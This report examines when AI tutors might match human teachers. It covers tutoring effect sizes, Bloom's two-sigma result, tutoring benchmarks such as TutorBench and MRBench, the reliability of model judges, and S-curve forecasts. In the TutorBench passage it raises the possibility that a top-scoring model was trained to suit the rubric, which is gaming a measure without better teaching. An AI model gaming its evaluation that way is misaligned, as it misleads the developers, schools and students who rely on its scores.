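# When AI will match human teachers and tutors, and how reliable predictions of AI's near-term effects have been

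## What a prediction about AI and teaching has to specify

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to what people type. Since late 2022, when chatbots that could hold an ordinary conversation became publicly available, students have used them for homework, teachers have used them to mark work and draft lessons, and several organizations have built tutoring products on them. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that publishes free lessons online, launched a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023.

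Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told an education conference in 2023 that AI would become as good a tutor as any human. GeekWire reported that this would happen "eventually" and gave no date. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) gave a deadline of 18 months, but for AI to help with reading and writing. Anyone checking Gates's prediction has to choose between these two versions.

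### The parts of a claim

The prediction "AI will soon teach as well as a person" doesn't specify the task, which people AI is being compared with, the measure, the date or the probability, so two people can agree with it and expect quite different things.

A prediction first has to specify the teaching task. Explaining, giving hints, diagnosing an error, marking and planning a lesson are separate tasks, and a tutor can be good at one and poor at another. *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn's review of research on one-to-one tutoring, found that tutors reliably spot students' errors but rarely work out the misconceptions behind them, and typically teach no better when given the diagnosis. A model that diagnosed misconceptions well would therefore beat most human tutors at that task, but its students might still learn no more than the human tutors' students.

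Specifying which teachers or tutors AI will match is just as important. Novice tutors tend to explain, while expert tutors let the student do as much of the work as possible. Classroom teachers have a different job, with perhaps thirty students at a time. "Human-level" means very little without a named group of people and a named measure, for instance "as good as novice tutors at giving hints, in the judgment of experienced teachers." The measure might also be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models), a quiz the following week, or a state exam at the end of the year.

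A complete version of the claim might read: "There is a 60% probability that, by the end of 2028, a randomized trial will find that seventh graders who study math with an AI tutor for a school year score at least as high on their state's test as seventh graders who spend the same number of minutes with trained human tutors." (A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group.) People can disagree with this prediction and check in 2029 who was right. It still needs a rule for cases such as two trials with opposite results, or no trial at all. Forecasters set rules in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true, and call them resolution criteria.

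### Four levels at which a claim can be true

| Level | What has to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test performance | A model does a teaching task as well as a named group of people on a fixed test | Benchmark scores, or teachers' blind ratings of replies |
| 2. Learning with intended use | Students who use the tool as its designers meant learn as much as students with human help | A randomized trial with supervised use |
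| 3. Ordinary schools | Students in ordinary classrooms use the tool enough to learn from it | Usage records, and trials that count every student with access |
| 4. The school system | Staffing, costs, timetables or national results change | National statistics over several years |

Level 1 predictions are capability forecasts, about what an AI system will be able to do. Predictions at the other levels are effect forecasts, about what will change in the world because of AI.

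The step from level 1 to level 2 fails more easily than one might expect, because a test scores the tutor's reply without measuring what the student learns. VanLehn points out that students rarely master a concept or skill from an explanation alone, though even experienced professors believe that a clear enough explanation will do. Novice tutors sometimes prompt too much, which reduces both the student's errors and the student's learning, so a transcript with few student errors can look like excellent tutoring when the tutoring was rather poor.

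The obstacle between levels 2 and 3 is that students may not use the AI. Students almost always do the assigned work in laboratory studies but often go off task in classrooms. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), by the National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), a Stanford University center that studies tutoring, collects some usage figures. In a study of 181,000 students with access to a supplementary math platform, 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week and 41% never logged on. In a pair of randomized trials of an AI tutoring platform in two school districts, 40% to 47% of the students who worked without human support never used it. Those who did averaged two to five minutes a week.

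Students can also get too little time with human tutors, so better software alone may not solve the problem. The Hechinger Report described a trial in which 9,000 students got tutoring in 2023–24 and 11,000 did not. The tutored students gained one or two months of extra learning, a small fraction of what earlier research had found. Each minute of tutoring appeared to help as much as in the earlier research, but the students got too few minutes.

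Level 4 is even further off. American school districts spent more than $7.5 billion on tutoring between 2021 and 2024. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reported that national test results in 2024 showed little overall change in reading since 2022 and only small gains in math. This is weak evidence against tutoring, since nobody knows what the scores would have been without it. It is better evidence that a method supported by good trials can spread widely while national averages barely change. Limited coverage is part of the reason. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) cites a national survey in which 37% of schools reported offering intensive tutoring by December 2022. Only a fifth of those schools strongly agreed that they could provide it effectively to every student in need.

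A tool can also succeed at a high level without succeeding at a lower one. For example, schools can buy a tool and rearrange the timetable around it but get little learning out of it. According to NSSA, published research on AI tutoring already lags behind what schools are doing.

### Effect size

Studies of learning use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common measure called the effect size. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual students' scores spread around the average. Researchers report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD).

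Suppose students without a tutor average 70 points on a test, students with a tutor average 73, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15. The effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a student from the 50th percentile of the untutored group to about the 58th. An effect of 2 SD on the same test would be 30 points, which would raise the tutored students' average to 100, a perfect score.

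A large reported effect is a reason to check the standard deviation used as the denominator. In a group of very similar students, the standard deviation might be 10, and the same three-point gain would then be 0.30 SD with no extra learning.

Kraft (2020), *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, proposed counting effects of 0.20 SD or more as large. Across 747 randomized trials with standardized tests as the outcome, the median effect was 0.10 SD. By fifth grade, students gain about 0.40 SD or less in an entire school year. An older convention, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Kraft argued that these labels mislead in education, where effects Cohen would call small are large compared with what most programs in real schools achieve. Kraft also gives an example of how results at levels 2 and 3 can differ. In one study of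 intensive math tutoring in Chicago, the effect of receiving the tutoring was 0.23 SD. Only 41% of the students who were offered tutoring took it up, and the effect of the offer was 0.13 SD.

### How much human tutors achieve

The most famous number in this field is far larger than any of these. In *The 2 Sigma Problem*, Bloom (1984), an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, reported that the average student with a good tutor finished about two standard deviations ("two sigma") above the average student in a conventional class of about thirty, and so above 98% of that class. He took this as proof that most students could learn far more than they do, and challenged researchers to get the same result without paying for a tutor for each child. People who build teaching software have quoted the figure ever since. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, titled his 2023 talk promoting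 Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution."

The evidence for the two-sigma difference was two doctoral dissertations, by Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to a conventional class, to "mastery learning" (the same class plus quizzes, feedback and a second quiz for students who did poorly on the first), or to tutoring. Each experiment lasted 11 lessons over three weeks. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, reread both dissertations for *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, in Education Next, and thought they were well designed. The two-sigma difference was real, but it does not measure the usual effect of tutoring.

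The tutored students had a tutor and also received the quizzes and corrections used in mastery learning. In von Hippel's reading, mastery learning without a tutor raised scores by about 1.1 SD, which leaves roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) splits the total into 1.2 SD for mastery learning and 0.8 SD for tutoring. The tutors also had special training, and their sessions replaced the class, whereas most tutoring only supplements it.

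The test matters even more. It covered three weeks of probability or cartography, topics the students had never met, and a big difference is much easier to produce when everyone starts from nothing. A 1982 analysis of 65 tutoring studies, which von Hippel cites, found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers had written and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. The first thing to check in a claim that an AI tutor "doubled learning" is therefore which test was used.

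A later review, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan, 2024), pools 89 randomized trials and puts the average effect at 0.29 SD, which would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The 2020 working paper version covered 96 studies and put the effect at 0.37 SD. Both numbers circulate, but the published one is better to use. Effects tended to be largest when the tutors were teachers or paraprofessionals (classroom aides) and when sessions took place during school, at least three days a week.

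Even 0.29 SD may be too much to expect of a large program. Across 265 randomized trials of human tutoring, Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 SD, higher than Nickow's group found, but much of it came from reading programs for young children. When they kept only programs closer to what an American district would run, measured by standardized tests, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Larger programs had more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and recent studies suggest that schools often carry them out less well. Part of the drop may also come from the denominator problem, because small programs often serve students who resemble one another.

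"As good as human tutoring" can mean an effect of 0.16, 0.29 or 2 SD, depending on which tutoring is the comparison. A product that matched the large programs, at 0.16 SD, would be useful but would fall far short of Bloom's 2 SD. It would also do little for national scores unless it reached most children. An effect of 0.16 SD for one student in ten raises the overall average by 0.016 SD.

Whether software had matched human tutors years before chatbots depends on which experiments one counts. In experiments that VanLehn reviewed in 2011, students with human tutors and students using older programs that gave hints and feedback on each step of a problem both did around 0.75 standard deviations better than students with no tutoring. But a later analysis of college studies, which Kulik and Fletcher summarize, found that students using such software did 0.25 standard deviations worse than those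 with human tutors.

### Base rates and the scoring of forecasts

The last part of a claim is its probability. A sensible starting point is the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects on standardized test scores in randomized trials of education programs were below 0.05 SD. A forecast that a new program will noticeably raise scores therefore starts from a failure rate of more than one in three, and the true rate is probably higher because failed trials often go unpublished.

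The answer depends on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases one counts. The US Department of Education once chose 67 programs for funding because they had already shown signs of success. Kraft reported in the 2020 article that 12 of them (18%) produced significant positive effects at scale. That rate is arguably the more relevant one for a claim at level 3. A forecaster can then adjust the base rate for the specifics of the case.

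A forecaster's probabilities can be judged only after the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the events they call 90% likely will happen. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

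The scoring is deliberately lopsided. Someone who says 90% every time and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09, which is very good. If the same person is right only six times in ten, the average is 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. They would have to be right seven times in ten to match the score from always answering 50%.

But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell a promising education program from a hopeless one, simply by giving the base rate as the answer to every question about new programs. The Brier score rewards telling them apart, because probabilities near 0 or 1 earn the best scores when they turn out right. Both measures need a decent number of forecasts, since one bold prediction that comes true is weak evidence of skill. Even if a forecaster's 90% predictions come true only six times in ten, any single one of them will probably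 come true.

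## How well language models tutor, mark and plan lessons in tests

Research on AI tutors examines what the tutor writes much more often than what the student learns. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models and found evidence about the quality of the teaching in 76, but measurements of human learning in only 10. Many of the 88 never set out to measure learning, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Still, anyone forecasting when AI will match human teachers has mostly level 1 evidence to use, largely because a benchmark can be rerun quickly whenever a new model comes out, while a trial with students takes months.

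### How a tutoring benchmark works

Researchers take a conversation between a student and a tutor and stop it where the tutor should speak next, usually just after the student has made an error or asked for help. They ask a model to reply as the tutor, and a person or a second model (a "model judge") marks the reply. Many benchmarks use a rubric, a list of criteria that a reply either meets or doesn't. The model's overall score is its average across all the conversations.

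*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, gives an example from statistics. In a class of 30 students, 5 study for 3 hours a week, 10 for 5 hours, 8 for 7 hours, 3 for 9 hours and 4 for 12 hours. A student who has to calculate the mean and standard deviation has got stuck partway and sent a picture of the unfinished work. The model has to give a hint without giving away the full answer.

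The model told the student to multiply hours by frequency for all five groups, add up the products and divide by 30. It asked whether the student's expression included the 9-hour and 12-hour groups, then gave the formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Srinivasa and colleagues show three criteria for marking this reply. The right-hand column shows how the reply does on each, on a plain reading.

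| Criterion | Weight | True of this reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the final answer (2.74) directly | −5 | No |
| Uses clear formatting or structure | 1 | Yes |
| Explains that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units | 5 | No |

The score is the total weight of the criteria that are true of the reply, divided by the total of the positive weights. If these three were the whole rubric, the reply would score 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17%. One more sentence about the square root would raise the score to 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. If the reply had included that sentence but also given away the answer, the penalty would bring the score back to (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or 17%.

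The student in this example seems to have left two groups out of the mean, and won't need the square root until several steps later. A tutor who asked only "Have you included everyone?" would score at most 17%, though that question is arguably the better hint. A rubric that expects one reply to cover everything is poorly suited to judging expert tutors, who leave the work to the student.

### Replies to a single mistake

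MRBench allows a more direct comparison with people, because human tutors replied to the same students. For *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) collected 192 math conversations that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. In one, the tutor asks what 5 times 6 is, and the student answers 50. Each conversation has replies from seven models and an "expert" human tutor, and 60 also have a reply from a novice tutor, for a total of 1,596 replies.

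Four people marked each reply on eight dimensions: whether it identifies the mistake, locates it, avoids revealing the answer, gives correct guidance, makes the next step clear, stays consistent with what the student has said, encourages the student and sounds natural. For each, they chose "yes", "to some extent" or "no" (or the equivalent for tone). The score is the percentage of replies that got the ideal mark. The markers didn't know which replies came from people, and one said in *Tutors of tomorrow?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the team's university in Abu Dhabi, that it was sometimes impossible to tell.

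| Replies with the ideal mark (%) | Novice | Expert | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B | Mistral | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 43 | 76 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 85 |
| Locates the mistake | 17 | 63 | 84 | 84 | 73 | 70 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 80 | 91 | 53 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| Gives correct guidance | 12 | 67 | 76 | 77 | 64 | 59 |
| Makes the next step clear | 2 | 76 | 46 | 74 | 70 | 61 |
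| Encourages the student | 90 | 92 | 38 | 16 | 15 | 55 |

Novices did very badly at almost everything except being nice and not giving away the answer, because many of their replies were along the lines of "this is a good try". Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, beat the experts at identifying mistakes, locating them and giving guidance, and was about level with them at making the next step clear. GPT-4 gave away the answer in 47% of its replies. ChatGPT had done worse in an earlier study cited by Maurya and colleagues, revealing the solution 66% of the time and giving incorrect feedback 59% of the time.

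Maurya and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet good enough as tutors, which is fair if the standard is an ideal tutor. But the best model of 2024 already scored higher than the experts in the same table on three dimensions. It was far behind them mainly on encouragement, where the markers usually rated its tone as neutral. The markers found no reply offensive, from a model or a person.

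It is unclear how well this result applies to expert tutors. For 132 of the conversations, the researchers counted the human tutor in the original dataset as the expert, and the "student" was a language model. The markers had postgraduate degrees in computer science but weren't required to have teaching experience. Experts may also have lost marks for teaching well. A tutor who asks "Why are you adding 10mph?" has probably spotted the mistake and chosen not to name it, but a marker looking for the mistake in the reply might not give credit for spotting it.

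*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, December 2025) is a similar analysis of 2,444 replies that experts, novices and seven models wrote to 296 conversations. It gave each reply 2 points for a "yes", 1 for "to some extent" and 0 for "no" on four of the dimensions (identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear), then compared the total with the average for all replies to the same student. Experts scored above the average and novices well below it. Llama-3.1-405B, Mistral and Claude Sonnet did well on all four dimensions and scored close to the experts. GPT-4 was strong at diagnosis but weaker at making the next step clear, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored about as badly as the novices.

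The four-part total leaves out whether the tutor revealed the answer, which makes GPT-4 in particular look better. It also leaves out tone and everything that happens after the reply. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun found that the models pressed students to check their answers or explain their reasoning less than the experts did, and that the models' replies were longer, more polite and harder to read. Replies that pressed the student tended to get higher marks, while politer ones tended to get slightly lower marks. The study used the same seven models as MRBench and conversations from the same two collections, so it examines the MRBench result more closely but doesn't independently confirm it.

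In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score newer models on the same four dimensions, but they didn't include human tutors. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 83%, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 81%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of these models, may well be the best at responding to mistakes, or the judge may be unable to tell good replies from very good ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 percentages, because people marked those.

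Whether a model can do the marking depends a lot on the model and the question. Maurya and colleagues tested two judges, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on their eight dimensions. Most of the correlations with the human marks were negative, meaning the judges tended to give higher marks where people gave lower ones. Both judges were small by current standards, and the researchers tried only one prompt.

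### Hints, explanations and feedback in the sciences

TutorBench is much larger than MRBench and covers more than math. Its 1,490 items are in high-school biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science. More than half (828) include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. Each item has 3 to 39 criteria, for a total of 15,220. People with a degree and experience in the subject wrote the questions, ideal replies and criteria.

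The items cover three tutoring tasks. In the first, a student is still confused about part of an explanation they have read, and the model has to explain that part in a way that addresses the confusion. In the second, the model assesses a student's solution, finds the errors and gives feedback. In the third, it gives hints, as in the statistics example. When Srinivasa and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2025, the models they tested averaged 47% on explanations, 52% on assessment and 54% on hints. The models were better at recognizing a student's correct and incorrect steps (54% and 53% of the relevant criteria) than at offering an alternative solution (42%) or an example or analogy (33%).

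Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score at launch, 55.7%, with GPT-5 at 55.3%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page has grown since then, and by late November 2026 the scores of the three best-known developers looked like this:

| Developer | Scores (%), from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.7; Gemini 3 Pro 53.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 36.1; GPT-5 55.3; GPT-5.2 53.5; GPT-5.4 Pro 56.6 |
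| Anthropic (with extended reasoning) | Claude Opus 4 49.7; Opus 4.1 50.8; Opus 4.5 51.2; Opus 4.6 53.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point. OpenAI's models improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but hardly at all after that. Google's got slightly worse over time, and only Anthropic's improved steadily. The leaderboard had no GPT model after 5.4 and no Claude model after Opus 4.6, so it doesn't cover the latest generation.

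But the top entry, a model called Muse Spark, is none of these. It scored 68.6%, twelve points higher than the next best. It may be a far better tutor, or its training may have suited this kind of rubric, and a single overall score can't show which. Adak and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes a training target, a tutor can improve on the measure without students learning any more.

Scores elsewhere stayed flat even though newer models are much better at solving problems, perhaps partly because solving and teaching are different skills. Adak and colleagues point to MathTutorBench, another benchmark, on which models' problem-solving and teaching abilities did not move together. They also describe tutors that developers had tuned to give direct answers, which did well at completing the task but badly on teaching quality. Forecasters who extrapolate from math scores to math tutoring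 therefore assume a link that the tests don't support very well.

A score of 56% on TutorBench can't be compared with a human tutor's, because no human tutor has a score on the test. A score of 100% would mean meeting every requirement that an expert listed after taking time to write an ideal reply, and a working tutor might fall far short of that. The researchers also made the test hard on purpose. They tried candidate items on five leading models and kept only those on which at least three scored below 50%. Models could therefore perform quite differently on the questions students usually ask.

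The model judge is better here than in MRBench. Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts rate each of 2,475 criteria, and compared their ratings with those of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.75, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.78. The judge also ranked Claude models below Google's and OpenAI's in the launch results, so there's no sign that it favored its own family. Part of the improvement probably comes from more specific questions, since "Does the reply explain that the square root gives the standard deviation?" is much easier to answer consistently than "Is the guidance good?" High agreement doesn't show that the criteria themselves are good, however.

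Srinivasa and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested ChatGPT's study mode, a setting that OpenAI designed with teachers to promote deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, more than eight points below plain GPT-5. Some of the gap reflected real faults, since study mode gave shorter replies that missed important points, and in one case it called a flawed solution solid. But it also often gave part of an explanation and then asked the student a question before going on. TutorBench marks only that one reply, and any benchmark that does so will tend to give lower scores to a product designed to explain in stages. The researchers accepted that the test is unsuitable for partial replies and left study mode off the main leaderboard.

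### Knowing when to help

A tutor who never gives the answer away isn't necessarily a good one, but many benchmarks score tutors almost as if that were enough. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compares the criteria of four benchmarks and finds that they mostly favor probing questions and guidance that stops short of the answer. A student who is lost sometimes needs to be told something, and even a gentle hint can be too much for a student who is ready for a harder question.

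*TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark released as a preview in August by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests how models choose between making a problem easier to get into ("scaffolding") and pushing the student to think harder ("rigor"). It uses transcripts of real online math tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7, in which experienced math teachers marked the moments when the tutor should have done one or the other. In one session, the tutor asked what 4/4 means, and the student just repeated, "Four fourths." The tutor then explained that the same number over the same number equals 1. A model that took over after the student's reply instead offered the example of a pizza cut into four pieces.

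In the benchmark's replay, described by Zhang, Ross and colleagues in *When Help is Unhelpful*, the tutor model gets the transcript up to the chosen moment and writes three turns. A second model plays the student and replies after each of the first two. A third model judges whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigor or helped too much. The test has 520 moments, half of each kind. The score is the share of moments at which the tutor did what the teachers thought was needed.

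Seven models took the test with two prompts. With the first, which was only an instruction to tutor well, the models helped too much and rarely pushed the student to think harder. With the second, which explained the choice between scaffolding and pushing, every model improved on every measure, though large differences remained between models. Even then, they mostly pushed by asking the student to explain an answer. Human tutors pushed in more ways and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

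The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.46 on scaffolding, 0.18 on rigor and 0.50 on avoiding too much help. With the plain prompt, the seven models scored in roughly the same range. With the better prompt, all seven beat the tutors on all three measures. Ai2 still say the better prompt narrows the gap to human tutoring without closing it, because by human tutoring they mean an ideal, tutoring that consistently fits the moment.

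The comparison doesn't prove that models tutor at a human level, because the teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have been better, and the human scores come from those moments. The tutors also weren't experts; according to Zhang and colleagues, they were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study program. At most, the comparison shows that a well-prompted model often does what experienced teachers consider right where a lightly trained human didn't, as far as the judge can tell.

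Even that conclusion depends on an unrealistic student. Claude Opus 4.6 played the child, working from a description of the real student's behavior and the full transcript, including what the student went on to say. The researchers hoped this would make the child's misconceptions last for a few turns, but they found that the simulated students still learned unnaturally well. Such a student can learn even from a bad explanation, which hides the tutor's mistake. Adak and colleagues list several flaws in simulated students, such as pretending to be confused about something they understand, and note that each one makes the tutor look better.

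The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also unreliable on rigor. Checked against the teachers' own descriptions, it found 90% of the moments when the recorded tutor had scaffolded but only 55% of those when the tutor had pushed for rigor, so the rigor scores are probably too low for both humans and models. When several teachers judged whether it was right to push for rigor, they were unanimous only 63% of the time. Claude models also played the student and did the scoring, and were among the tutors tested, which is a reason for caution about the results.

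### Whole courses and other subjects

Five turns is a tiny part of tutoring. A child who meets the same tutor every week for a year needs someone who remembers what went wrong last month, brings it up again at the right time and notices when the plan isn't working. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes a benchmark called EduClaw-Bench, which tests this with a simulated 30-day course. Almost none of the combinations of model and software tested, including some with GPT-5.5, kept up strong tutoring to the end. The learners were simulations that drew on data from real students, so the caution about simulated students applies here too. But if simulated students tend to make a tutor look better than it is, these poor results are more worrying.

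Most research doesn't test memory. Adak and colleagues found that the tutor kept an explicit estimate of what the student knew in only 20 of their 88 studies, and used it to decide what to do next in 14 of those. Only 9 studies combined such an estimate with a teaching strategy that responded to it and some result for the student. Personal attention is supposed to be the main advantage of a tutor over a class, but there is little evidence that AI tutors adapt to the individual over time.

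Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, checked 1,971 AI and 135 human tutoring sessions for six teaching behaviors, such as asking the student to explain or leaving room for an attempt before showing a solution. They examined complete hour-long sessions as part of a larger study with real students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. A session got credit if a behavior appeared even once, which favored longer sessions and wordier tutors. The human tutors also spoke, while the AI tutors typed. Models from the same company scored alike, and scores did not overlap between companies. This suggests that teaching style depends more on how a company trains its models than on how powerful the model is. If so, a company could improve tutoring quickly by working on it, but without that work even much more capable models could tutor no better.

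Math and science dominate this work, largely because their answers are easy to check. There are some exceptions. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on case studies of students with challenging behavior. ELBench, another benchmark in Edtech Insiders' summary, has separate parts for basic education and higher-order educational development. It was used to test two models made for education and seven general ones, and neither education model came first in either part.

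Even within computing, results can change with the details of a course. *CSTutorBench* (2026) has 17 questions on the colored blocks that children use to program VEX robots. All 11 of the smaller models tested used vocabulary suitable for the age group at least 94% of the time, but their accuracy about what the blocks do ranged from 41% to 94%. The weaker models described functions that don't exist, and a child would have no way of knowing this. Size was a poor guide to overall score, since a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77% and one with 30 billion scored 52%. With only 17 questions, the exact percentages don't mean much, but a general benchmark would not have revealed these errors.

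### Marking, lesson planning and feedback on teaching

Teachers spend a lot of their time on work that students don't see. Tests of AI on this work are weaker than those of tutoring, and they rarely include a human doing the same job.

TutorBench's assessment task is the closest these benchmarks come to testing marking. In one item, a biology student has to choose the question most relevant to the Calvin cycle, the part of photosynthesis in which plants build sugar. The student correctly writes that the cycle uses a molecule called ATP to build three-carbon compounds, which is what option B is about, but then picks option A. A good marker has to notice that the student knew the relevant fact and still drew the wrong conclusion. The 2025 models tested at launch averaged 52% on this task, and no teachers marked the same work for comparison.

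MRBench, TutorBench and TutorMoments contain no student essays, so good scores on them don't show that AI can mark English or history. The results for models that judge tutors' replies give a rough idea of where the difficulty would lie, since that task is similar to marking short pieces of writing. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with experts slightly better than the experts agreed with one another when each criterion covered one specific thing, and the two older judges failed when they had to rate broad qualities such as guidance. Essay marking involves both kinds of judgment. AI would probably do better at judging whether an essay "cites two pieces of evidence" than whether it "develops a convincing argument", but that is a guess from a different task. Adak and colleagues caution that findings from math and programming may not carry over to open-ended subjects.

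The evidence on lesson planning only compares AI models with each other. In the second part of StudentBench, 51 expert GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans, each pair for the same student's practice test. They judged whether the plan picked the right topics, grouped them sensibly, put the important ones first, divided the time well and included useful test-taking strategies. They preferred Anthropic's models, especially the Opus versions. None of the plans came from a human, so Northcutt and colleagues couldn't test whether the experts would have preferred plans they had written themselves. The plans were also for an hour with one student and a known exam, so the ranking doesn't show how well the models would plan a term for thirty children at different stages, which is a different task.

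The same experts rated the practice problems in each plan, and student disputes provide some check on those ratings. Students could click a button to dispute an answer, and they did so for about 11% of the math problems they answered from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model. A dispute doesn't prove an error, because the student may be wrong. But models whose problems the experts rated higher also tended to have fewer disputes, so the ratings probably reflect real differences in quality.

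Zhang and colleagues compared models with experienced teachers at reading a transcript and describing what the tutor had done, which is most of what a coach does when giving feedback after a lesson. They needed to know whether a model could do this as a teacher would before using one as the judge in TutorMoments. All the models they tried were good at noticing scaffolding but much worse at noticing when a tutor had pushed a student to think harder. Of the cases teachers had described, Claude Opus 4.8 found 55%, GPT-5.5 found 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each found 43%. Claude Opus 4.8 also caught about two-thirds of the moments when at least one teacher thought the tutor had helped too much, and four-fifths of those when two or more did. Teachers tended to write about whatever had mattered most in the moment, whereas the models recounted it turn by turn, even when told to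 keep to the main points.

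## Estimating when models will match human tutors

To put a date on human-level tutoring, a forecaster needs a series of scores, a curve that extends the series into the future, and a human score for the curve to cross. The usual curve is S-shaped. Scores on many benchmarks climb slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models run out of items to get right. The formula is

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

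where s(t) is the score at time t, measured in years, and e is the constant 2.718. L is the ceiling, the highest score any model could get. The score reaches half the ceiling at time t0, which is also when it rises fastest. The number k sets how steep the curve is.

Rearranging the same formula gives ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − t0), where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's score to the points still available, and it grows by k every year. A forecaster who assumes a value for L can therefore calculate k from two dated scores.

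Suppose the best model scores 55% on a tutoring benchmark one year and 70% the next, and human tutors score 90%.

| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Value at 55% | ln(55/45) = 0.20 | ln(55/40) = 0.32 |
| Value at 70%, a year later | ln(70/30) = 0.85 | ln(70/25) = 1.03 |
| k, the growth in one year | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Value at 90% | ln(90/10) = 2.20 | ln(90/5) = 2.89 |
| Wait after the 70% score | (2.20 − 0.85) ÷ 0.65 = 2.1 years | (2.89 − 1.03) ÷ 0.71 = 2.6 years |

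A straight line through the same two scores would reach 90% in 1.3 years, and would pass 100% eight months after that.

Nobody knows the ceiling in advance. It is below 100% if some criteria are wrong or contradict each other, or if the judge misgrades good replies. With a ceiling of 91%, the wait in the example grows to 4.2 years, and with a ceiling of 90% or less, the curve never reaches the tutors' score of 90%. The human score affects the estimate even more. If tutors would score 75% on the test instead of 90%, the wait falls from 2.1 years to less than five months, and if they would score 65%, the models are already ahead.

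### Dates from real tutoring scores

TutorBench is the only tutoring benchmark in the previous section with scores for many models over more than a year under one scoring rule. The table shows the curve applied to pairs of scores from the leaderboard of Srinivasa and colleagues, with a ceiling of 100%. Most of the dates come from the models' version names, but GPT-4o's is its public release date.

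| Scores used | When the curve reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, 36.1% (May 2024); GPT-5, 55.3% (August 2025) | 2028 |
| Best score of any model: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.7% (June 2025); Muse Spark, 68.6% (November 2026 at the latest) | 2030 at the latest |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 49.7% (May 2025); Opus 4.5, 51.2% (November 2025) | 2042 |
| Best score without Muse Spark: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.7% (June 2025); GPT-5.4 Pro, 56.6% (March 2026) | 2063 |

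The dates are 35 years apart, mostly because some estimates include one model that others leave out. The two scores in the last row differ by one point, and each has a margin of error of about one point. The true slope could therefore be zero, in which case the row gives no date.

Enough time has passed to check the first row. Fitting the curve to OpenAI's models in August 2025 would have given a forecast of about 64% for March 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 56.6%. That is a big miss for a seven-month forecast. The method was an ordinary one, applied to scores that had just risen by 19 points.

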